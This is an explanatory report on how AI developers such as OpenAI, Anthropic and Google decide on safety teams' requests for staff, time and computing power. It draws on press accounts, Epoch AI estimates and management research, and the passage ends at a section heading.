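# How AI developers decide on requests for safety staff and computing power

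## What safety teams ask for, and what is known about the answers

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employ safety teams alongside the teams that build and sell the models. Safety work includes research, testing, monitoring and security intended to prevent harm from AI systems, though each company defines it differently. It requires skilled people and compute, which is processing capacity on AI chips. Other teams want the same people and chips, so executives have to decide who gets them. Outsiders know fairly little about how executives decide, and much of what they do know comes from people with an interest in how those decisions are seen.

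An ordinary request might come six weeks before a company plans to release a new model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the safety team wants to find out whether the model would help an intruder break into a hospital's network. It asks for 500 chips for three weeks, or 252,000 chip-hours (500 chips, 24 hours a day, 21 days).

AI developers use chips for training, inference, evaluation and monitoring. In training, the developer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to do internal work. In evaluation, the team gives the model many tasks and scores the results. Most of this is inference, although testers sometimes train a copy of the model further to see what someone determined to misuse it could get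 from it. In monitoring, a second system, often an AI model itself, checks what the first one does and flags problems. Unlike evaluation, monitoring continues for as long as the model runs.

### What a team can ask for

The 500 chips are research compute, set aside for a project that will end. Monitoring needs more compute as use of the model grows, whatever the safety team plans, so an executive who approves it is agreeing to an expense that rises with the business. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI says its new monitoring requires about a fifth more compute. If that share applies to the workload being monitored, a job on 1,000 chips needs roughly 200 more. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment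 that uses tools.

A safety team can add people in two ways. It can ask for headcount, the number of posts it may fill, and then recruit, or it can ask for engineers who already work elsewhere in the company. The second way is faster because those engineers know the systems, but another manager loses them. Anthropic did this on a large scale in late 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus for the company's share sale, so the second group alone was about one employee in fifty.

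A safety team also needs access to the model it is testing, which a company can withhold even if it grants every other request. The clearest recent case involves an outside tester. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, got no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. An internal team is much closer to the model than a foreign agency is, so the case shows only that access requires separate permission.

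Safety teams also ask for time. The team in the example could do the same 252,000 chip-hours of testing on 250 chips if it had six weeks of running time instead of three, so a later launch date can substitute for more chips. A delay can also provide things that more chips can't, such as a chance to fix the problems that the tests find. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to Mathur; ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also covered the decision. OpenAI says that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Top leaders at each company decided on the delay, and neither company has tied its delay to a particular request from a safety team.

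### Why money does not replace chips

Over a few years, Anthropic can probably add something like 500 rented chips for its safety team without taking any from other teams, but it may not be able to do so within six weeks. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, concludes from the way Anthropic pays for its data centres that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

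Developers buy capacity long before they use it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that Anthropic must book much of its computing power years ahead, before it knows what customers will need. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put the company's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and described most of them as noncancelable. Late buyers face higher prices and demanding terms. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprint of another Wall Street Journal article, reports that cloud providers demand multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 percent up front, and that the one-year rental price of a common Nvidia chip has risen 60 percent in a year. Some announced capacity never appears. Arcee, a start-up, had secured money and chips from a partner,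 but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late.

One emergency purchase shows how long it can take to get more computing power. In late March 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk to negotiate for capacity, according to the Hindustan Times, and in May the two sides announced a deal. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share prospectus: $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with capacity ramping up during May and June. Even with a co-founder negotiating and that much money, the first chips took a month or more to arrive, and the rest came later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also phoned Meta to look for capacity, but Meta decided against it for the time being. A safety team with a launch six weeks away can therefore expect little help from that market.

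Companies also dislike keeping a large reserve of chips, because unused chips cost money, though some sign for more than they expect to need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too many. Anthropic's chips are busy enough that it capped customers' usage at peak hours and, according to one unnamed source, schedules training around those hours.

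The 500 chips therefore have to come from elsewhere in the company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies this choice with an economic model in which a developer divides a committed stock of compute among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get worse service now. If it comes from capability research, each new capability arrives later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, the better source depends on how much customers gain once the period of rapid development is over. If they gain a lot, they lose a lot from delay, so the compute should come from customers. If the gain is below a certain threshold,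 the developer should cut capability research as well.

In the model, when development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers early cuts that chance to 51 percent. This is within one point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. However, the 75 percent is an assumption, and an outside regulator sets the limits in the model. The model is useful for showing what has to be given up, but it provides no evidence about what executives actually give up.

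Safety teams also need staff and chips at the same time. Someone must write the hospital-network tests, keep the job running when machines fail, and read the results. If the company releases the chips on Monday but the engineers who can use them don't arrive until the fifth week, a three-week test finishes after the launch. A fully staffed team can still lack the computing power to run its larger experiments, and this shortage is better documented. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, still had about 25 members when the company dissolved it, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

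### The possible answers

Approval means the team gets what it asked for in time to use it. Partial approval gives it less, and the harm can be out of proportion to the cut. If the executives grant 200 chips, for example, the full set of tests would take seven and a half weeks. That is longer than the team has, so it must drop some tests and decide which dangers to leave unexamined.

A refusal is an explicit decision not to grant the request. Kahn's sources say OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, despite a public pledge of a fifth of the company's compute. A deferral postpones the decision or leaves it unmade, whether or not anyone tells the team. Asking a team to come back after the next budget round may be reasonable for a two-year research programme, but for a team with a launch in six weeks it amounts to a refusal that nobody has to justify.

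A developer can also take back computing power that it has approved. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Senior researchers can lose computing power too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Less than two years later, the Hindustan Times reports, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Neither account concerns a safety team in particular, but both suggest counting the chips a team received, which may differ from the number approved.

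Dai's own departure fits none of these outcomes. He had found that Google's Gemini model could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game, and he wanted to work on the problem. After talking with colleagues, he concluded that he would not get the compute inside Google, and he left to start a company. If other researchers reason as he did, a company could truthfully report very few refusals and still have left a line of work without enough compute.

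### How far to trust the accounts

Released internal documents and sworn testimony are the best evidence. A budget sheet or an email from the week of the decision shows what people asked for and what they were told, before anyone had a reason to change their account. A witness under oath risks punishment for lying. The accounts of refusals at OpenAI and of paused projects at Google include neither kind of evidence. Shazeer's note to his team comes closest, but the public knows it only from journalists' descriptions.

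Company statements come next. The company knows what it did, and its own employees could contradict a specific claim, such as 100 people moved or a 20 percent overhead. The channel also matters, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties that one in a blog post may not. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, as The Indian Express reports, that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Vague statements deserve much less weight. Google told the Los Angeles Times that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its most important priorities, a claim that would be hard to prove wrong whatever the company did.

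Named former employees stake their reputations on what they say, and readers can ask how they would know. Leike co-led the team whose requests were at issue, so he is about as good a witness on that subject as outsiders will get. Others knew a company well but address a different question. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, calls its safety culture broken in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, but his criticism is that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, which is not evidence about who got chips. Former employees can also have a stake in what others believe. Dai and several of the other former Google researchers in the Los Angeles Times now run start-ups, which benefit if talented people believe that compute is easier to get outside Google. However, one of the founders, Anna Goldie, volunteered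 that Google had offered her more compute to stay.

Anonymous sources rank last because the reader cannot check who they are or what they saw, but they may be the only people willing to talk. Kahn's half-dozen sources feared for their jobs or for shares they had already earned, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the shares of people who criticised it. Their accounts are probably not six independent observations, since they may have heard of the same refusals in the same meetings. But the accounts did differ. The sources agreed that the shortage was real, but one disputed the claim that it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and said that it had plagued the team from the beginning. Taken with Leike's public statement, their reports carry more weight than their low rank suggests.

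A harder problem is that refusals may be more likely to become public than grants. A researcher whose request is refused may resign and talk to a journalist, while one who gets 500 chips has less reason to do so. Suppose a company grants 80 requests and refuses 20, and the press reports five of the refusals and two of the grants. The public would then conclude that the company refuses most of its safety teams' requests, even though it refuses only a fifth of them.

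Companies, by contrast, publicize the requests they granted when doing so reflects well on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the employers they turned down. He regards this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may be. It also gives Anthropic more reason to announce that it has moved 100 people to safety work than to announce that it told a team to wait. Bitter refusals and flattering grants are therefore over-represented in public, while routine answers, deferrals and requests that nobody bothered to make hardly appear. As a result, no one can work out an approval rate from the public cases.

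A published log of requests and outcomes would settle a good deal, but current proposals ask for less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer record every workload on its chips, publish the totals by use, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. Developers presumably don't do this routinely already, or the proposal would have little point. In one made-up example of such a disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to systems that check for misuse and 4 percent to research that does little to make models more capable. A safety project that also improved the models would count as capability research, so the last figure would not capture all safety work. The totals would also show how the chips were used, including those that stood idle, but not what any team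 had asked for. A company could report 4 percent after granting every request from a small safety team or after turning most requests down.

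## How computing power is divided among teams

The 500 chips in the hospital-network example are a tiny part of what a leading developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. If the safety team wants H100s, it is asking for about 0.03 percent of that, and its three-week test would use roughly as much computing as OpenAI's whole fleet does in nine minutes. A company of that size can spare 500 chips in principle, but it has usually promised its chips to somebody already, so whether the team gets them depends on who can move chips from one project to another.

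### How much there is to divide

Epoch estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do as many basic operations per second.

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
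| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the power into a number of chips based on which chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, gives 1.64 million chips, so the estimate looks fairly solid.

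The Anthropic figure is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, but the reported spending suggests that Anthropic may have had even less. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to the memo, it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

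Epoch has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. At Meta, the lab competes for compute with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users. Epoch guesses that the lab gets about half of Meta's compute, but calls its reasoning "vibe-sy".

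All five figures are nine months old, and compute has grown quickly since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

Developers divide compute among final training runs (which produce the models they release), the research and experiments behind those runs, and inference for customers. The best breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch estimates that it spent another $2 billion on research, assuming that the company spread the cost over two years. Inference took about a quarter of the total, and research and development (R&D) took the rest.

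Epoch concludes that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, Epoch's high estimates are 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour, or about $1.2 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute. The low estimates give $130 million.

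By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. R&D spending on compute had risen from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, so researchers had more chips than before, but the share used to serve customers had doubled. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. None of these figures lists safety work separately. A safety team's experiments presumably count as R&D, while monitoring a released model counts as inference.

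A developer may not be able to move all the compute counted as its own to research. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft use roughly 10 percent of the compute that Epoch counts as Anthropic's to run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers.

### OpenAI

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's procedure than about any other developer's, though they have pieced it together from accounts given in different years. According to press reports of a 2025 interview with Brockman, top executives first split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small operations team reassigns chips as projects end.

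OpenAI's top executives have changed since then. Fidji Simo, who ran the product side, went on medical leave, and in May 2026 Brockman officially took over product strategy, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* reports that he also kept control of the infrastructure build-out. Simo then left, and in July Brockman took charge of the ChatGPT business too, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

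In August, *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a report in The Verge that Sam Altman remained chief executive while Brockman ran the company day to day. That month, Brockman told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Brockman now oversees both the products that need chips and the effort to get more. He probably has a large say in how much computing power goes to research, but none of these reports establishes who sets the split.

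The division of research compute looks more stable. In a December 2025 podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen wants the research staff of about 500 to learn the company's priorities partly from who gets compute. If half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D, the projects averaged nearly 3,000 H100 equivalents each. But the list ran from frontier models to small experiments, so a typical project probably had far less.

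Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects that "we just can't fund right now". He also said people try creative ways to make "backroom deals" for chips. A safety team that relies only on its place in the spreadsheet may therefore lose chips to a team with better connections.

By June 2026 Chen was making what he called "more directive" allocations. In another interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he described giving large blocks of compute to a few bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can use for projects they believe in or to adjust the allocations from above. The interview came out after Brockman had taken over product strategy, so this part of the procedure was probably still in place after at least the first of the 2026 changes.

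Chen named three main areas of research. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning teaches it to reason by rewarding good answers. The third area combines alignment, roughly the work of making models behave as intended, with post-training, which refines a model after the first stage. If each area has its own three to five bets, an alignment project must either compete with product improvements for one of them or have a manager who will give it computing power from a flexible pool.

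OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times that draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got no computing power, or too little to test their ideas. Teams working on image and video models felt neglected, and OpenAI has since closed its Sora video generator.

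Even senior researchers could have their requests refused. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study models that keep learning from new data. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist, who thought the company's existing approach was more promising, and Tworek left in January 2026. On this account, the chief scientist's scientific views could decide a request. That may be reasonable, since someone has to choose, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on one or two people's judgement.

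Chen rejected the newspaper's description, telling it that long-term, foundational research accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that all R&D, including work on the next product, used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. He may have meant the majority of research compute, or he may count nearly all research as foundational. His narrower claim in December, that exploration gets more compute than training the final model, fits Epoch's 2024 figures better. But Epoch's research category includes trial runs that prepare for a large training run, which few people would call exploration.

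In May 2024, Kahn reported that OpenAI allocated computing power through a quarterly budget and that researchers could request extra capacity, called flex compute, between budgets. The report relied on anonymous sources close to the Superalignment team, whose flex requests were mostly refused. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and executives including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. No later account confirms that either procedure is still in use. The reviews that Chen holds every month or two may have replaced the quarterly budget, or OpenAI may use both.

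The flexible pools that Chen described in 2026 resemble flex compute, but a team's manager allocates them instead of executives. Suppose the hospital-network team realises in the week after a quarterly budget that it needs 500 chips. Under the 2024 procedure, it could ask executives for flex compute or wait almost three months, by which time the model would be out. Under the 2026 procedure, its own manager could approve the request the same day if the pool still had 500 chips. If the manager had already allocated the pool, the team would have to ask Chen and Pachocki, whose next review might come after most of the six weeks had passed.

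Allocating compute seems to be getting harder at every level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an April 2026 interview that the pain of deciding how to allocate it "goes up, not down, over time" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The choices had not become easier even though OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the two previous years.

### Google

Google has tried two very different systems for dividing compute. Until 2023 it had two AI labs, and in one of them, Google Brain, researchers bought their own compute. Former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie told Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times reprinted, that each researcher received credits to spend on chips, at a price that moved with demand. For example, using invented prices, 100 credits might buy 100 chip-hours on a quiet night at one credit each, or 25 in a busy week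 at four credits each.

Goldie said that some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Pooling matters because many experiments are useless below a certain size. Five people with enough credits for 20 chips each can together run an experiment that needs 100.

A market like this lets a safety team start a project without persuading an executive that the project is important. But chips become expensive when everyone wants them, which is likely in the weeks before a launch, when a safety team most needs to test. The system may also have depended on models being small. Former employees said that until fairly recently a researcher didn't need much compute for a meaningful project. A team planning a large training run would have to outbid most of the lab or get its chips some other way.

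In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London lab, which had a more top-down structure. Current and former employees say that most of the compute now goes to people on high-priority projects, such as improving the Gemini model. Goldie said that at her start-up she doesn't "need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission". She probably didn't mean the number literally, but her remark suggests that decisions about chips at Google could be made far above the person who wanted them.

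According to Dai, Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it runs short whenever the company trains a large model. In a severe case in 2024, a shortage paused projects for a quarter. This account comes from Dai, who was there, but nobody has published a list of the paused projects or said how many there were. For a safety team working towards a launch date, a three-month pause would usually end the project.

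The priority system also changes what people ask for. Dai said that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those requests easier to accept. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, said that joining the big training run at top labs brings compute and promotion, and that the "stick" is that "you won't have any accelerators [AI chips] if you don't". Under such a system, a safety researcher has a reason to present a project as a product improvement, and to drop it if it can't be presented that way.

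Ioannis Antonoglou worked on Gemini, the favoured model, but still felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training. He left in 2024 to start a company with a colleague who shared his view.

Google replied with the statement about a "rigorous, ongoing process", in which it also said that it balances the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure DeepMind can build cutting-edge models because everything else at Google depends on them. He has also admitted that Google is short of computing power in the near term. These statements do not contradict the former researchers. If leaders reserve chips for the most advanced models, and cloud customers have signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work, a small research team will be among the last to get computing power.

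Google can still find computing power for someone it badly wants to keep. Goldie said that Google offered her about as much computing power to stay as her start-up later obtained after raising $335 million. An executive could apparently redirect chips from another team when losing a researcher seemed worse than leaving that team with less.

Both Brain and OpenAI have used the word "credits", but for nearly opposite systems. Researchers at Brain already held credits and decided how to spend them, whereas, according to the newspaper, researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for them.

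### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

There appears to be no comparable public account of how Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI divides compute among its research teams. OpenAI's and Google's procedures are easier to see because OpenAI's research chief gives long interviews and former employees of both companies have talked to reporters. This difference in available information doesn't show that safety teams at the other three companies do better or worse.

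Most of what outsiders know about the other three concerns allocation above the level of the research team. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI points out that he didn't say whom he counts as a researcher or whether the figure includes full-sized training runs. Even if the claim is true, the average could be high because one enormous project has most of the chips. Early in 2025, before it began hiring heavily for the lab, Meta had said that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business.

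SpaceXAI shares the chips of its parent company, SpaceX, with paying tenants. SpaceX has rented an entire data centre and part of another to Anthropic, and it has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. At that price, 500 chips would bring in about $4.2 million a month. A SpaceX executive can therefore put a fairly exact price on letting a safety team use them, but the benefit of the team's tests is much harder to state in dollars.

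### What happens when a large run grows

The effect of Google's 2024 training run on other researchers would have depended on who had to give up chips. Suppose, for example, that a lab has 100 units of research compute. One large training run uses 50, a few other large projects use 25 in total, and ten small teams, one of them a safety team, use 2.5 each. The large run then needs 70 units, and the lab can't buy more in time.

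Under fixed quotas, the small teams keep their 25 units and the other large projects have to use less computing power. The alternative is to let the large projects keep what they have and divide the remainder among the small teams.

| | Before | After, with fixed quotas | After, when small teams share the remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large training run | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Other large projects | 25 | 5 | 25 |
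| Ten small teams together | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Each small team | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The large run grew by 40 percent in both cases. When the small teams share the remainder, they lose 80 percent of their compute, because they absorb the whole increase and started with only half as much as the large run. A test that would have taken the safety team three weeks now takes fifteen. If an experiment needs at least 2 units to be worth running, no team can run it alone. Four teams would have to pool their compute, as the researchers at Brain did, and three of them would have to wait.

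Fixed quotas protect the small teams by shifting the loss to the other large projects, which lose 80 percent of their compute. Those projects probably have powerful managers who will ask executives to break the quotas, so the quotas hold only if the executives refuse. Quotas can also waste chips in quiet periods, if a small team has nothing ready to run and can't lend its share. The flexible pools at OpenAI give partial protection. They protect a manager's total if executives leave it alone, but the manager can still take chips from the safety team to rescue another project.

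If a team's quota is a fixed number of chips, its share of the company's compute gradually shrinks as the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A team that held 1,000 of them throughout would have gone from 0.26 percent of the company's compute to 0.06 percent. If the models it had to test grew along with the company's compute, the same 1,000 chips would cover less of the work each quarter. A quota set as a percentage avoids this, but the company and the team have to agree on what it is a percentage of and when to measure it.

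## How competing requests are judged, and why safety work may lose

A request for 500 chips can fail long before an executive compares it with other requests. Joseph Bower's *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970) follows investment projects through a large American company with many lines of business. People close to a product noticed a problem, such as a factory that couldn't keep up with orders, and worked out a project to solve it. A more senior manager, often the head of a division, then decided whether to back the project. Bower called this backing "impetus". Managers staked their reputations on the forecasts for projects they backed, so they chose carefully. Top managers usually approved the projects that reached them.

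Top managers influenced the result mostly in advance, by setting targets and deciding how to reward their subordinates. For example, if an AI company judges its head of safety partly on whether launches happen on time, the head of safety may decide that this is the wrong month to ask for the hospital-network tests an engineer has proposed. The proposal then stops without the executives having refused it. A team with a powerful sponsor is more likely to get what it asks for, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had one in Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist.

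Bower's evidence is old and comes from factories. OpenAI's research chiefs say they go through about 300 projects every month or two, so they probably look at individual projects more closely than his top managers did. But OpenAI also gives managers pools of chips to hand out, and a project needs only the manager's backing to get chips from one of these pools.

*Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) looks at the same process from the position of middle managers, who compete for executives' attention because executives can attend to only a few issues at once. A manager chooses how to describe the issue, whom to bring along, and whether to raise it privately or in a meeting. The hospital-network team could ask for "additional cyber evaluations", or it could go to the executives with the company's lawyers and describe an attack that would be traced to the new model. The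 paper offers theoretical propositions and doesn't test which approach works. It points out that managers who raise issues risk their own credibility, which seems to matter a good deal for safety teams. A team that warns of danger before three launches and finds nothing each time may struggle to get executives' attention before the fourth, even if all three warnings were reasonable.

### The project with the highest return

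The simplest account of how executives choose among the requests that reach them is that they fund whatever they expect to earn the most. Jeremy Stein modeled this mathematically in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). In his model, a headquarters cannot raise enough money for every good project, but it can move money from one division to another. He called this "winner-picking". It can make the whole company more valuable, but a worthwhile project can still lose because a better one needs the money.

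Stein also found that a headquarters may choose better among similar projects, because executives who are equally overoptimistic about all of them still rank them correctly. A safety test and a new product feature are very different, so errors in judging them are unlikely to cancel out.

Even executives who make no errors can turn down safety work that is worth doing, because they count only the company's share of the benefit. They would value a safety project at s × Δp × L, where s is the share of a disaster's harm that the company would bear, Δp is the reduction in the disaster's probability, and L is the total harm it would do.

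Here is an example with invented numbers. A wave of attacks on hospitals, carried out with the new model's help, would do $10 billion of harm. The tests have a one-in-five chance of finding a dangerous weakness. The company would fix what they found half the time, and a fix would cut the probability of the attacks by two percentage points. Multiplying these gives a Δp of 0.2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.002), so the tests are worth $20 million to society. Patients, hospitals and insurers would bear most of the harm and the company only a tenth, so the tests are worth $2 million to the company. A product team wants the same chips to improve a coding tool. That would earn the company $5 million, and customers would gain another $5 million beyond what they pay. Each project costs $1 million.

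| | Hospital-network tests | Coding tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the company | $2 million | $5 million |
| Value to everyone else | $18 million | $5 million |
| Total value | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million |

The executives choose the coding tool, although the tests are worth twice as much in total. Only if the company bore more than a quarter of the harm would the tests be worth more to it than the tool. If it bore less than 5 percent, the tests would be worth less to it than they cost, and the executives would refuse the team even idle chips.

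For very large disasters, the developer's share of the loss, s, shrinks as the total loss, L, grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion bears at most 5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster and at most 0.5 percent of a $10 trillion one. Executives who thought only about the company's money would treat the two as equally bad. Liability law, regulators and angry customers can raise s, and many executives presumably care about harm to others whether or not the company pays for it.

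The formula also leaves out commercial benefits, such as customers who buy a model because it was properly tested. Δp is the least reliable number in the formula. Nobody can reliably estimate a change of 0.2 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened, so a sceptical executive can halve the figure without being obviously wrong. Δp also depends partly on how executives respond to the test results. If they intend to launch on time whatever the tests find, Δp is close to zero and the computing power used for the tests is wasted.

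### The team with the most power

Executives may also give more to teams that are hard to refuse. The best-known evidence comes from a university. In *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process* (1974), Pfeffer and Salancik measured each department's power by interviewing department heads and by counting its seats on the main university committees. The two measures largely agreed. More powerful departments got a larger share of the budget, even after the researchers allowed for workload, national ranking and number of faculty.

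They also tracked budgets and teaching staff over time. Both rose and fell with the workload in weaker departments but depended on it less in powerful ones, which could lose students and keep their money.

The study covered one university and found a correlation. A department may be powerful because it brings in something the university needs, such as research grants, so rewarding it may be partly sensible. Later work suggests politics matters more at some times than at others. In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Hills and Mahoney (1978) found coalition politics easiest to see when resources were relatively scarce. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, a field study of how managers set a data-processing department's staff budget, found less bargaining than the researchers had expected.

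Chips are scarce at every leading AI developer, so the university findings suggest there would be plenty of politics in dividing them. A person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times reprinted, that getting research done becomes "increasingly political" for people outside the central teams. This is one anonymous person's impression. A test would check whether a safety team's allocation rises when its leader joins the group that divides the chips, while the team's workload stays the same. There appears to be no public study of this kind at an AI developer.

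### The work that is easiest to measure

A team can lose chips even when no senior leader opposes it, if its manager's bonus depends on something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an employee who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who can pay only for results it can measure. Suppose an extra hour on one task adds $30 to the employee's bonus and an extra hour on another adds $10. If the hours are equally tiring, the employee spends them all on the $30 task, and will divide them only if an extra hour on either task adds the same amount. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, an extra hour on it adds nothing to the bonus, and any bonus for the other task draws effort away from it.

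Holmström and Milgrom concluded from this that an employer who cares about both tasks may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus. People usually put some effort into a job without extra pay, and a flat salary gives them no reason to put all of that effort into the work the employer can measure.

An AI company can easily tell whether a launch happened on time and how a new model's benchmark scores compare with the old one's. The hospital-network tests produce no comparable number. If they find nothing, the model may be safe or the tests may be poor. A manager with 500 chips to allocate and a bonus tied to the launch would therefore lean towards using them for the launch, while sincerely believing that safety matters.

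Inventing a safety score only partly solves this. If the company rewards staff for raising the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, they will raise it, perhaps at the expense of rarer dangers that the score leaves out. The theory also predicts that exploratory research into new kinds of AI will suffer, because it is just as hard to score.

### The disaster that doesn't happen

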